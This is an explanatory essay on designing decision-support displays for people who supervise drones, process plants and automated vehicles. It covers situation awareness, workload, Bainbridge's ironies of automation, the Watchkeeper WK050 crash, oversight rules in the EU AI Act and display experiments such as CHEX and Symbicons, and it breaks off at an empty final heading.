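# User-centred design of decision support for people who supervise autonomous systems

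## What supervisors of automated systems do and what decision support is for

In supervisory control, a computer runs a machine or process from moment to moment while a person, the supervisor, sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, as do operators in nuclear control rooms and chemical plants. Supervisors seldom control the process by hand and often cannot see it, so they depend on decision support: the displays, alerts, projections and recommendations that help them notice a problem, understand it and act on it. In user-centred design, designers base this support on the supervisor's tasks and abilities and test it repeatedly with the people who will use it.

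### From flying one drone to overseeing several missions

Military drones show how the job changes. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) describes three roles in operating a single uncrewed aircraft. A vehicle operator looks after the aircraft and its flight, a sensor operator handles the camera or other payload, and a mission commander keeps track of the whole mission. Two or three people usually fill these roles. The US Department of Defense wanted to replace that crew with one supervisor who, together with a suite of automation, would manage several vehicles on several missions at once. The supervisor would check whether each mission was still likely to meet its goal, and would leave the crew's more detailed checks, such as the aircraft's height and the camera's aim, to the software until there was a reason to step in.

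In commercial drone delivery, one person can now supervise several drones. When Mims (2019) reported on the delivery company Flytrex for the *Wall Street Journal*, it had one person for every drone. Its chief executive, Yariv Bash, expected that one person would eventually handle a dozen, but thought that for at least another decade a human would have to pay attention the entire time each drone was in the air. By October 2026 Trevor Wischnewsky, a Flytrex remote pilot in Dallas, supervised up to 10 drones at his busiest, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. He follows the deliveries from an operations centre, using data from GPS, lasers and other sensors, and acts as a safety net rather than flying the drones himself.

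The lone supervisor is partly a simplification, though, because automation can remove the need for a pilot per vehicle and still require a team of people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of five large field experiments with swarms of ground and air robots for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes a human team with five roles. A swarm commander set the objectives and revised the plan without directing the robots, a swarm operator turned the plan into tactics, and others looked after the health of the swarm and the work in the field. Cook and Smallman also expected future supervisors to work together, and they note that earlier attempts to give each operator more aircraft, such as a programme for the Predator drone, had limited success.

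### Monitoring, detecting, assessing, deciding and intervening

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to define the field. In *Automation*, he divides supervision into six functions that form a loop: planning, programming the computer, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a research review for the US Army by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), points out that how much monitoring and intervention a job requires depends on how good the planning and instruction were.

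Cook and Smallman divide the work of supervising a mission under way into monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding. Suppose one of several drones has an engine that is starting to overheat.

- **Monitoring** means following the engine's temperature, oil pressure and speed over time, against some idea of what is normal.
- **Detecting** means recognising that a reading has gone wrong, or is about to.
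- **Assessing** means working out whether anyone can fix the fault, how long that would take, and what the aircraft and the mission risk if the present plan continues.
- **Deciding** means choosing a course of action, such as carrying on, taking a shorter route or bringing the aircraft home.
- **Intervening** means putting the choice into effect, by giving the automation new instructions or by taking over from it.

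As automation improves, what supervisors monitor changes. Instead of watching the oil pressure themselves, for example, they have to make sure that the software is monitoring it properly.

Researchers usually regard monitoring as the hardest part of the job. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gave the classic explanation. It drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950, which showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A monitor must also know what correct behaviour looks like, which is difficult when the right values change during the process, as they do in batch chemical production. The computer may be taking more variables into account, and faster, than any person could, so nobody can check its decisions one by one as it makes them. A good automatic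 controller can also hide a fault, because it compensates for a drifting variable for as long as it can, and the trend becomes visible only when it is already out of control.

Studies of pilots support this. Chen and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Mumaw and colleagues in which pilots noticed only 1 of 32 unexpected mode changes in an automated aid. In another experiment, by Muthard and Wickens in 2002, pilots detected about 30% of the changes that should have led them to revise their flight plan. The detection rate in the first experiment is far too low to be explained by bad luck, even with only 32 cases.

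A supervisor with ten drones in the air has less reason to be bored than someone who watches a steady process, but must keep shifting attention from vehicle to vehicle, which is difficult. People respond more slowly and make more mistakes just after they switch tasks. In one simulated robot game that Chen and colleagues describe, the delay was several seconds.

### Situation awareness and workload

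Two concepts recur in almost all research on supervisors. The first, situation awareness, has three levels in the definition that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Newsroom America recounts an incident from Wischnewsky's work that illustrates these levels. The wind suddenly picked up seconds after a drone had taken off, and Wischnewsky intervened and returned it safely. Noticing the wind is the first level, understanding that the drone was now exposed to it is the second, and expecting the flight to become unsafe if it continued is the third.

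A person can have some of these levels without the others. Chen and colleagues describe a 2006 simulation by Cummings and Mitchell in which operators controlled four drones with varying amounts of automation. When the automation acted unless the operator overruled it, operators perceived and understood the situation best, but they were no better at projecting what would come next. They also destroyed more targets by mistake than they did with less automation. A display that keeps a supervisor well informed about the present may therefore do little to help them project what the situation will be when an intervention takes effect.

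Interruptions also reduce situation awareness. In an earlier study by Cummings, instant messages drew people away from the simulated missiles they were supervising, and they were less aware of the situation when they returned. This matters for decision support because alerts are interruptions too.

Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. Automation is supposed to reduce it but does not always do so. In a 2002 experiment that Chen and colleagues review, Ruff and colleagues had people control up to four simulated drones with an automated aid that was right 95% of the time. Some participants had to approve each action before the aid carried it out, while others could only veto. Those who gave approval felt a higher workload because they kept double-checking the aid's proposals. Two years later, the same researchers found nearly the reverse under time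 pressure. Workload rose for people who could only veto and stayed about level for people who gave approval. We therefore cannot say which arrangement creates less workload without knowing how much time the supervisor has.

The number of vehicles one person can manage also depends on the vehicle, the automation and the display. Cummings and Guerlain found in 2007 that performance began to suffer beyond 16 simulated missiles, close to the limit of 17 aircraft found in studies of air traffic controllers. Other researchers have put the figure for drones lower. The number falls as each vehicle needs more manual attention, so a figure from one system is a poor guide to what people can manage in general. The lightest possible workload is not a sensible target either, given what the vigilance experiments found about people who only watch.

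### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's paper is best known for a wider argument that includes the trouble with monitoring. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system, but can automate only the tasks that he or she knows how to automate. The remaining tasks stay with the operator, and may be an arbitrary collection for which nobody has planned any support. They tend to include the rare and difficult cases, since the predictable ones were the easiest to automate.

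The operator is also less prepared for those cases than before. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be clumsy at the controls. Knowledge of how the process behaves, which people build up by acting and seeing the results, fades too. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to do this. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

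Bainbridge added that the first generation of automated plants might be relying on skills their monitors had gained by running the process by hand, which their successors would not have done. Flytrex's hiring fits this pattern. The company requires its remote pilots to hold a federal drone pilot's certificate and complete a training course lasting weeks so that they can take over a drone if they have to, but their job does not normally involve flying.

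*Ironies of Automation* is a brief paper that bases its argument on earlier studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits. Later experiments support parts of it. In 2008 work summarised by Chen and colleagues, Manzey and colleagues gave people an automated aid for diagnosing faults. The aid improved their performance overall, but about half of them followed it when it produced a wrong diagnosis, and those who had worked with the highest level of automation did worse when they returned to manual control. Bainbridge noted that the argument does not apply where a shutdown is simple and cheap, because the automation can shut the process down and nobody needs to take over. This is not possible for an aircraft in flight. The argument applies well to other settings where such a shutdown is not an option, and *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's blog post, extends it to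 office work in which AI agents carry out the tasks and a human operator supervises them.

Decision support exists to narrow this gap between what supervisors must do in an emergency and what they are able to do. Since people cannot stay alert to rare events, alarms have to alert them. Since they come to the problem unprepared, displays have to show quickly what state the process is in and where it is heading. This is easy to do badly. Bainbridge warned that many flashing red lights will confuse an operator, and that a display which is ideal for normal conditions can disguise the start of abnormal ones. Cook and Smallman remark that adding a second layer of automation to watch the first gives the supervisor one more system to monitor.

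### User-centred design

Cook and Smallman trace user-centred design to *User-Centered System Design*, a book that Donald Norman and Stephen Draper published in 1986. Its central idea was that design should aim first to support users and their needs. Engineering-led design, by contrast, starts from the technology and fits the human role to it afterwards. Over the following years, Norman and others turned the idea of user-centred design into design principles, rules and checklists for finding faults in an interface.

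The International Organization for Standardization has formalised user-centred design in ISO 9241-210, which calls it human-centred design. The process is a cycle that goes back to an earlier standard, ISO 13407 of 1999. Designers first establish the context of use, meaning who the users are, what they are trying to do and under what conditions. They then specify the resulting requirements, produce design solutions, evaluate those with users, and repeat whatever the evaluation has shown to be inadequate. In *Methods to support human-centred design*, a guide to the older standard, Maguire (2001) adds a planning step at the start and continues the cycle until the design meets the team's usability goals.

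Context includes more than the task. Maguire gives the example of a bank machine, which will be much more usable if its designers have considered people who use it at night, in bright sunlight or from a wheelchair. For a drone supervisor, context would include the length of a shift, the number of vehicles and the messages that keep arriving from colleagues. Repeating the design cycle matters because early versions can be very crude. Users can try a realistic task on a paper mock-up of a screen, and the designers can correct a misunderstanding before anyone writes software based on it.

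Maguire expects usable systems to reduce errors, raise productivity and require less training. He is referring to interactive software in general, most of which people use actively and often. A supervisor's display has to work on the rare occasions when the automation fails, and a design team can easily test it for weeks without a failure occurring by chance.

For supervisory systems, the cycle has five stages: task analysis, task allocation, information requirements, prototype and evaluation. Task analysis is difficult when the job is new, because designers normally study people who already do the work. In 2013 hardly anyone was supervising several drones on several missions, so Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on existing uncrewed systems. They reasoned that the core work would still have to be done in twenty years, by supervisors with the same attention and memory as today's operators.

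## How user-centred design departs from engineering-led design

Engineering-led design fits the supervisor's role and display to the technology and the data it produces. The label comes mostly from critics rather than engineers. The approach is sound in that a drone must be able to fly before anyone can supervise it. Engineers can divide the drone into an airframe, an engine, a radio link and software, have different suppliers build these parts, and test each one against a written specification. A screen that shows the readings from every part is then quick to build and helps technicians find faulty parts.

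User-centred design starts with the supervisor's job and then works out what technology that job needs. It therefore needs human factors specialists while the system's main functions can still change. Human factors is the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their work with machines. The table compares the two approaches in their pure forms, although most real projects mix them.

| | Engineering-led design | User-centred design |
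|---|---|---|
| Starting question | What can the technology do? | What does the supervisor have to achieve? |
| Unit of analysis | Component or function | Task or decision |
| Start of human factors work | After engineers have settled the main functions | Before they settle them |
| Human role | Whatever the automation cannot do | A share of the work that suits people's abilities |
| What the display shows | The data that sensors and software make available | The information that the supervisor needs |
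| Success | Each part meets its specification | Supervisors notice problems and handle them well |

For the drone with the overheating engine, an engineering-led display would show the engine's sensor readings and sound an alarm when one passed a set limit. A designer who began with the supervisor's decision would ask whether the drone can still finish its mission. That depends on how fast the engine is heating up, how much flying remains and how far away the nearest landing site is. This data may already exist in separate parts of the system, but no team had a reason to combine it.

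Human factors specialists have fewer options the later they join a project. Those who arrive late can still change a colour or rewrite a procedure, but they can hardly ask for an additional sensor or a different division of work between the supervisor and the software.

### The argument that supervisors need new displays

Cook and Smallman base their case for user-centred design on three premises: human abilities will stay much the same while automation improves, supervising a vehicle is a different task from operating it, and different tasks need different displays. If all three are true, displays designed for operators will serve supervisors badly.

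The claim about human abilities concerns basic limits on how much people can attend to, how much they can hold in memory, and how quickly they can work through a problem step by step. These limits probably won't change during the life of a control system. But people can do more within them as they gain experience, because an experienced operator recognises at a glance a pattern that a novice has to piece together. The claim therefore counts against any design that requires unbroken attention, but training is still useful.

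Supervision differs from operation, since no single instrument shows whether a mission will meet its goal. But a supervisor who takes over an aircraft becomes its operator for a few minutes, and needs its height and speed while flying it, like any other pilot. New displays will have to keep the information from older displays easy to access.

Experiments support the claim that different tasks need different displays. Smallman and Cook (2013), in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, summarise their earlier studies of naval displays. Participants monitored an airspace and, after an interruption, had to report any changes that mattered tactically. They did poorly with a conventional display, which showed only the current situation, and worse with an instant replay of what they had missed. They did far better when the software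 picked out the changes for them.

An inherited display may still suit the new work, but designers can only find out by checking it against that work. Cook and Smallman accept this, since part of their project was to assess which features of existing drone displays were worth keeping. Their argument is a good reason to distrust an inherited display until someone has tested it with supervisors.

### The plant mimic display

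Process plants adopted supervisory control long before the armed forces did. In the 1970s, distributed control systems moved much of the operators' work from the plant floor to central control rooms, where they oversaw the process on screens. The designers of those screens already had the piping and instrumentation diagram, an engineering drawing that shows every vessel, pipe, valve and instrument in the plant. The usual display, called a mimic, copies this drawing and adds the current reading beside each instrument.

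This was a reasonable choice because the drawing already existed, the staff knew it, and every sensor had an obvious place on it. A mimic also suits some tasks, such as working out which valve will isolate a leaking pipe.

The mimic is much less suited to monitoring, because it shows current readings but not how they are changing. Suppose a tank has an alarm set at 80% full, and its level has risen from 50% to 68% in the past half hour. At that rate the alarm will sound in 20 minutes. The mimic shows "68%", just as it would for a tank that had stood at 68% all day. To notice the rise, the supervisor must remember the earlier figure, and do the same for perhaps dozens of other readings on the screen.

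Smallman and Cook, who visited an oil refinery and a chemical plant in Texas in 2011, describe the result as reactive monitoring. Controllers respond to alarms, so they begin to diagnose a problem only after it has developed and time is short. Each alarm goes off when a single reading crosses a fixed threshold, whatever else is happening, and a serious fault can set off a flood of them. In proactive monitoring, by contrast, supervisors look for drift away from normal while there is still time to investigate it.

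Experienced staff already go to some trouble to work proactively. Nuclear operators have printed out their control screens and written later values on the paper. Others have added small trend graphs to the mimic, making it more cluttered. Military drone operators, whose displays are similarly dense, told Smallman and Cook that they circled important figures on their screens and noted the starting values for comparison.

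These workarounds are good evidence that the displays lack something, since people would not go to this trouble for information they already had. They are weaker evidence for any particular replacement. Smallman and Cook developed a set of trend symbols for a manufacturer of control systems and had a patent pending on them, but they do not report testing the symbols against a mimic. They also acknowledge that a supervisor who monitors proactively, concentrating on a few key indicators, may be slower to notice a problem if the designers chose the wrong ones. This risk is smaller with a crowded mimic, which leaves little out.

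### The crash of Watchkeeper WK050

An inherited display can hinder routine monitoring, as the mimic does, and the crash of a British Army drone shows what can happen in an emergency. On 13 June 2018 a Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone made by Thales, crashed during a training flight from West Wales Airport. It hit a tree near a school in Aberporth, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) reconstructs the accident from a report by the Defence Safety Authority, which investigates British military accidents.

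An automatic system lands the Watchkeeper drone while two pilots monitor it from a ground control station. On this flight, one pilot read out each stage of the landing from the main display while the other watched for warnings and followed the video from the drone's camera. An instructor, a spare pilot and someone keeping the flight log were also in the cramped station.

The wind was gusting across the runway at up to 15 knots. The drone touched down further along the runway than planned, and the landing system did not detect the ground. The system aborted the landing, as its designers intended, and the drone began to climb for another attempt. Meanwhile, it had drifted off the side of the runway and over the grass.

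The crew did not realise that the drone was climbing. They had turned the camera to face backwards, the standard way of protecting it during a landing, and grass filled their screen. Air traffic control had just reported a touchdown. The first pilot believed the drone had landed and run off the runway, so he or she ordered an abort, four seconds after the system had started one itself, and cut the engine two seconds later. The drone was 40 feet up by then. It glided across a road and into the tree.

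Lynch compares what the crew did with what the system's design assumed they would do. Under that assumption, the pilots would have responded to the report of a touchdown by checking the main display for the words "ground contact" and then "free roll", meaning that the drone was rolling along the ground. They would instead have seen a notice of the automatic abort, an increasing altitude and a positive rate of climb, and would have left the drone to go round again. But they were watching the video, and the abort notice, although it lit up red, was inconspicuous and made no sound. The emergency checklists did not help either, because they listed cutting the engine as the immediate action, with no prior check that the drone was in free roll.

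The main display showed everything the pilots needed, so this design would have passed an inspection that only checked whether each item was present. The camera also worked properly, but it was intended for reconnaissance, not as a landing aid. To discover that a crew would trust the video over the instruments, the designers would probably have had to watch a crew handle an aborted landing with the video running.

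### What an accident can say about a design process

The evidence does not show that engineering-led design caused the crash. After the crash, Lynch reconstructed the work as imagined with help from human factors specialists and four experts on uncrewed systems. This reconstruction does not record what the designers at Thales had in mind. When the Ministry of Defence (2019) released the accident report, it withheld technical details of a contractor's system and processes because they were commercially sensitive, so the public cannot tell from the report how much the designers tested the display with crews. A team using either approach might have produced the same faint warning or added a buzzer.

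Lynch acknowledges that hindsight is another difficulty. Anyone who knows that the drone was climbing will see the abort notice as the most important thing on the display. The crew did not know this, and had seen drones drift off the centre line at that airport before. We also cannot learn from one crash how often other crews noticed the same warning and acted correctly.

Other Watchkeeper losses had different causes. In a 2014 crash, the automation wrongly registered a landing while the drone was still on its final approach, and the drone pitched into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. Janes reported that two crashes in 2017 exposed shortfalls in the flight-control system and in the drone's ability to operate in cold weather. Better displays might not have saved any of these aircraft. Still, Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety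 Authority, criticised Thales and the ministry over the 2017 crashes for "providing a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper".

Larger samples also show a mix of causes. Lynch cites a review of 68 accidents involving US military drones between 2011 and 2014, which classed 38% of the causal factors as unsafe acts and 53% of those acts as errors of judgement or decision. Such errors were therefore about a fifth of all the causal factors, which is enough to make decision support worth improving but leaves many problems for conventional engineering to solve.

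### The case for starting from the technology

The most obvious of several good arguments for engineering-led design is that user-centred design takes time, specialist staff and access to users, who are usually busy. In *Challenges and emerging practices in design of automation*, Vatn, Johnsen and Saghafian (2023) report interviews with 14 experts from industry and academia, most with links to oil and gas, shipping or aviation. The experts named resources as a major obstacle to user-friendly design, and said it was hard to reach users with relevant experience early enough.

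They also thought it was a mistake to economise on design, because changes become far more expensive as a project advances and a poor design adds to the cost of daily operation. This is plausible, but Vatn and colleagues found that clear calculations of the savings seemed to be lacking, so a project manager can reasonably ask for proof that user-centred design pays for itself. The participants were also probably inclined to favour user-centred design, since the researchers recruited them through a human factors network.

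Certification and compatibility are reasons to leave existing equipment alone. No redesign can match the record of a control system that has run safely for years, and regulators may have to approve the system again if it is changed. Staff know how to use the existing system, and it works with the equipment around it. One of the experts said that adding a new support system was "much easier than touching what is already in operation". Vatn and colleagues found that designers in safety-critical fields often hesitate to alter a working system for fear of making it less safe.

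The weakness of this argument is that additions change the supervisor's job even when every old component stays the same. The same expert found that each new system competed for attention with everything already there. Another expert described operators who face many automated systems at once, on different screens and with different logic. An organisation can add one well-tested product after another and end up with a control room that nobody has tested as a whole. Compatibility is a better reason to keep particular displays that supervisors can still use, as Cook and Smallman propose.

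Training is often the cheapest remedy for a difficult interface, and sometimes it is enough. Lynch recommends more of it, but it is hard to train people for rare events, which are the ones supervisors are there to deal with. The Watchkeeper simulators could reproduce about 71 emergencies, while the system has 760 failures and alerts, which could in theory combine into more than 288,000 pairs. Most of those pairs would never occur, but the WK050 crew did meet a combination that the simulator could not produce: an automatic abort together with a drift off the runway and a misleading video. A louder warning would have been useful in any of these situations, whether or not the crew had rehearsed it.

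The most serious challenge to user-centred design is that better automation could reduce the need for supervision. The drone WK050 had already aborted its landing and was climbing away when the pilot cut the engine. If the crew had done nothing, it would probably have tried to land again. An engineer could reasonably conclude that the system should restrict what the crew can do, for example by disabling the engine cut in flight.

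That might well have prevented this crash. As a general policy, it requires the automation to be right about its own situation, and in the 2014 accident the automation was wrong about the same thing, whether the drone had landed. While such errors remain possible, someone has to be able to detect them, and that person will have had less practice than before. Where a machine can shut itself down safely, which is the exception Bainbridge allowed, designers should have it do so, since no display is likely to be as effective.

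### Human factors inside the engineering process

Few people now defend a pure version of either approach, and the practical question is how to give human factors a secure place in an engineering project. The nuclear industry has the most formal answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses NUREG-0711 to review how applicants deal with human factors when they design or modify a control room. Its 2012 revision has twelve elements. The early ones include a review of experience at similar plants, function allocation and task analysis. Later ones cover the interface, procedures and training, validation of the whole system with operating crews, and monitoring once the plant is running.

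Reviewers can examine the analysis behind a control room as well as the finished product. An applicant who chose the displays before studying the operators' tasks would struggle to supply evidence of that analysis. Engineers remain responsible for the reactor, and human factors specialists have their own work to deliver at each stage.

Other industries can use process standards such as ISO 9241-210 and, for control centres, ISO 11064. Vatn and colleagues favour these standards because they prescribe user involvement and repeated testing. A standard that specified particular screens would soon be out of date. The experts they interviewed were less confident in standards, and one said "you can create a poor system and be in line with guidelines". A team can hold every prescribed workshop and learn little, which is why the final test with real crews is so valuable in the nuclear procedure.

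### What the law requires

The EU is starting to require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively (AI Act, *Article 14*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, correctly interpret its output, override that output and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much.

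Article 14 requires a result but does not prescribe a task analysis or a test with users, so a company could try to comply by adding a stop button and a page of warnings to a finished product. WK050 shows why that would be inadequate. The Act does not cover military drones, but the crew had what amounted to a stop button, and pressing it brought the aircraft down because they had misread its state. Article 14 does require stopping to leave the system in a safe state, and a designer can hardly ensure this without studying the circumstances in which a supervisor would press the button.

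None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI that is a regulated product or part of one from 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes AI used in critical infrastructure.

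The same regulation removed machinery from Article 14's direct scope. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Civil aviation also has its own rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes those rules for AI safety components. Many supervised systems, such as industrial robots and delivery drones, will therefore come under sector rules that may differ in detail from Article 14.

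There is also an exemption for older designs. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies the expense of recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to leave an old interface unchanged.

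Germany's road traffic act defines the supervisor's job for highly automated vehicles on public roads and requires a "Technical Supervisor" to do it. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024) built and tested a workplace for this role, and they list its duties in *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*. The supervisor approves alternative manoeuvres, switches off the automated driving function if necessary, assesses the vehicle's signals about its own condition, and contacts the passengers after an emergency stop. The job does not include steering or braking by remote control.

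A vehicle that meets a situation it cannot handle must first stop by itself in a safe place. The supervisor steps in only after it has stopped, and the law does not allow the intervention to be time-critical. By placing this demand on the vehicle's engineers, the law largely removes the sudden takeover that makes supervision so difficult elsewhere. The approach suits road vehicles because they can usually stop, although stopping can sometimes cause harm. Schrank and colleagues mention an incident in which Cruise robotaxis blocked an ambulance and delayed a patient's journey to hospital.

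## User needs and user preferences

A designer who calls a display user-centred may mean that it gives users what they need for the job, that it gives them what they asked for, or that they helped design it. A display can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. For example, a drone supervisor might ask for live video from every aircraft but need an early sign that one of them will not finish its delivery. Supervisors on the design team might argue for the same video.

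Needs and preferences usually match. In a 1994 review of published interface comparisons, Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy found that people generally preferred the interface they performed better with. A year later, the engineering psychologists Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens drew attention to the exceptions. *When Users Want What's NOT Best for Them*, their article, is cited by later display researchers as a warning against choosing displays by preference. Some of the best-documented exceptions come from research for the US Navy by Pacific Science & Engineering, the firm where Smallman and Cook worked.

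### Realistic icons and simplified symbols

Around 2000 the Navy was interested in consoles that show an airspace in perspective, from above and to one side, with miniature models of the aircraft and ships. Conventional consoles show a flat map with an abstract symbol for each craft. *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control* (Smallman, St. John and Cowen, 2002) reports that users consistently and strongly preferred the perspective view. They also rated the miniature models above the symbols and expected to do better with them. But *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) reports that users identified craft better with the symbols in tests of naming, memory and visual search.

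The icons did badly because many ships look alike, and so do many aircraft. Realistic pictures of a cruiser and a frigate are hard to tell apart, whereas a designer can make abstract symbols as different as necessary. However, the icons made it clearer whether a craft was an aircraft or a ship, and people found and remembered a craft's heading more easily when the whole icon turned to point the way it was going.

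The researchers therefore designed a hybrid, the Symbicon. It places the letter or logo from the military symbol inside a simple outline of a ship or aircraft, which turns to show the craft's heading. In *Symbicons*, Smallman, Oonk and colleagues (2001) tested it on 36 students who did not know the military symbols. Twelve students saw Symbicons, 12 saw realistic icons and 12 saw conventional symbols. After studying a poster for five minutes, they looked at one image at a time and named one attribute aloud as quickly as they could: the type of craft, its heading, whether it was an air or sea craft, or whether it was friendly. Each attribute had 160 trials.

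Students named the type of craft about 0.4 seconds faster with Symbicons than with icons, and about 12% more accurately. But they did just as well with the conventional symbols as with the Symbicons, and the three designs did not differ reliably overall on the other attributes. Some of the advantage over icons came from the letters, since a "C" strongly hints at "cruiser". But students were also faster with symbols that had no letter.

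The experiment is good evidence against using realistic icons to identify craft, but it is poor evidence for Symbicons. Smallman and colleagues concluded that their data "do not make a compelling case for Symbicons", and suspected that naming one image at a time was too easy a task. Symbicons did better in a later experiment, in which people searched a display for particular craft. In that experiment, Symbicons were at least as good as both alternatives on all four attributes. Smallman and Cook later wrote that controlled studies had confirmed the advantages of Symbicons, but did not mention that ordinary symbols had matched them in the naming test. The researchers did not ask the students in the naming test which design they liked, so the evidence that preference and performance diverged comes from the team's other studies.

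Users who prefer perspective views are right about some tasks. In one experiment that Smallman and colleagues review, people were better at placing a chain of antennas across hilly terrain, out of sight of enemy positions, when they used a flat map. When they only had to pick the most promising of three routes, they were much faster with a perspective view. A perspective view conveys the shape of the land well but makes exact distances and positions ambiguous. Knowing that users prefer it therefore helps a designer little unless the designer also knows whether the job requires understanding the shape of the land or judging exact distances and positions.

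### Instant replay and a list of changes

Supervisors who return from an interruption have to find out what has changed. *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) describes a 2003 experiment in which undergraduates monitored a simulated airspace of 13 or 40 aircraft and reported the most threatening changes, sometimes after a minute of mental arithmetic. With a display comparable to those on Navy ships, they correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence ratings fell by 26% after they tried the task.

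Other participants used CHEX (Change History Explicit), which detects changes and lists them in a table beside the map. Selecting an entry highlights the aircraft concerned. On the crowded display, CHEX improved identification speed by 80% over the ordinary display. It was also 40% better than a version with red circles around the changed aircraft and a table not linked to the map.

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) describes the experiment behind the poor result for instant replay mentioned earlier. The experiment compared CHEX with a replay that showed people what they had missed at 20 times normal speed. Each of the 35 participants, many of them members of the public, used one of five versions of the display. They monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, each with five interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds. The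 table combines the response times from this paper with the detection rates that Smallman and St. John give for the same experiment.

| | Ordinary display | Instant replay | CHEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a change that happened while the person was watching | 17 seconds | 22 seconds | 1 second |
| Time to report a change that happened during an interruption | 23 seconds | 32 seconds | 10 seconds |
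| Share of changes reported | 60% | 60% | 100% |

Replay slowed people down without helping them find more changes, because a change is as easy to overlook in a replay as it is live. In another version of the display, small red triangles marked the changed aircraft on the map. People with this version missed few changes but made more errors than anyone else. They could see which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how they had changed.

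The evidence that people wanted replay is weaker. St. John and colleagues did not ask participants to rate it, and they describe its appeal to users and human factors professionals as "anecdotal". Participants used it 31 to 34 times per scenario, about six times per interruption, and never cut back. St. John and colleagues attribute this to misplaced faith in the tool, which may be right, but the participants had no better tool available.

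The test also favoured CHEX, because the software made no mistakes and listed exactly the changes that participants had to report. On a real system, somebody has to define which changes matter. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, call this an important challenge because a busy airspace produces many trivial changes. They propose simple filters based on a task analysis.

Decision aids caused a more serious problem in a study that gave people more to do. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, had 62 students defend a simulated ship. The students had to classify aircraft by threat, estimate how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and launch missiles at them. One group had a table of changes modelled on CHEX, another had a timeline of approaching aircraft, and the rest had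 no aid. After an interruption, students with either aid took longer than those without one to resume work and return to their normal decision speed, and they defended the ship less well. Their eye movements suggested that they were concentrating on too small a part of the screen.

Earlier studies found that both aids improved situation awareness. The students in the 2015 experiment may still have needed to know what had changed, but they also needed enough attention for the rest of their work. Designers who study one task and ignore the rest of the job can misjudge what users need, just as users can prefer the wrong display.

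### Naive realism

Smallman and St. John attribute people's preference for displays that serve them badly to naive realism, which they define as misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. Seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete, though it is none of these. People therefore expect a display that looks like the world to be as easy to understand as the world seems to be.

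- **Seeing is not effortless.** Countless different scenes could produce the same flat image, and the brain has to make assumptions to decide which one it is looking at.
- **It is not accurate.** In a perspective picture, distances into the scene shrink faster than widths do. Viewers tend to assume that both shrink at the same rate, so they increasingly underestimate distances towards the back. This mistake appeared in 71% of the line drawings made by a large sample of psychology students. People rarely discover it in daily life because it is negligible within arm's reach, where they can check by touch.
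- **It is not complete.** In a 1998 experiment by Simons and Levin, an experimenter asked passers-by for directions. Two men then carried a door between them, and a different person took the experimenter's place. Most of the passers-by did not notice.

The theory covers realism in time as well as in space. A screen that shows only current values, as the plant mimic does, is realistic in time. Smallman and Cook argue that users crowd the mimic with readings partly because they overestimate how well they can search a cluttered screen. They designed trend symbols called Trendicons as a remedy.

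Naive realism might also help explain why the Watchkeeper crew believed the camera picture over the instruments, although the air traffic controller's report of a touchdown would have misled them even without it.

The experiments provide good evidence for one part of the theory, that people overrate their ability to notice changes. Participants' confidence dropped in the 2003 experiment, which is direct evidence of this, and they also underestimated how much CHEX would help them. It is harder to show that this overconfidence causes the preference for realism. People may simply like what is familiar or attractive. Smallman and St. John also mention a more rational motive, that users may want realism to stop designers from leaving out information they need. Two experiments on understanding terrain, reported in a later paper with the same main title, *Naïve Realism*, supported the theory. But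 the same small group of researchers proposed the theory, invented most of the alternative displays and ran most of the tests, so independent replications would be valuable.

### What to ask experts

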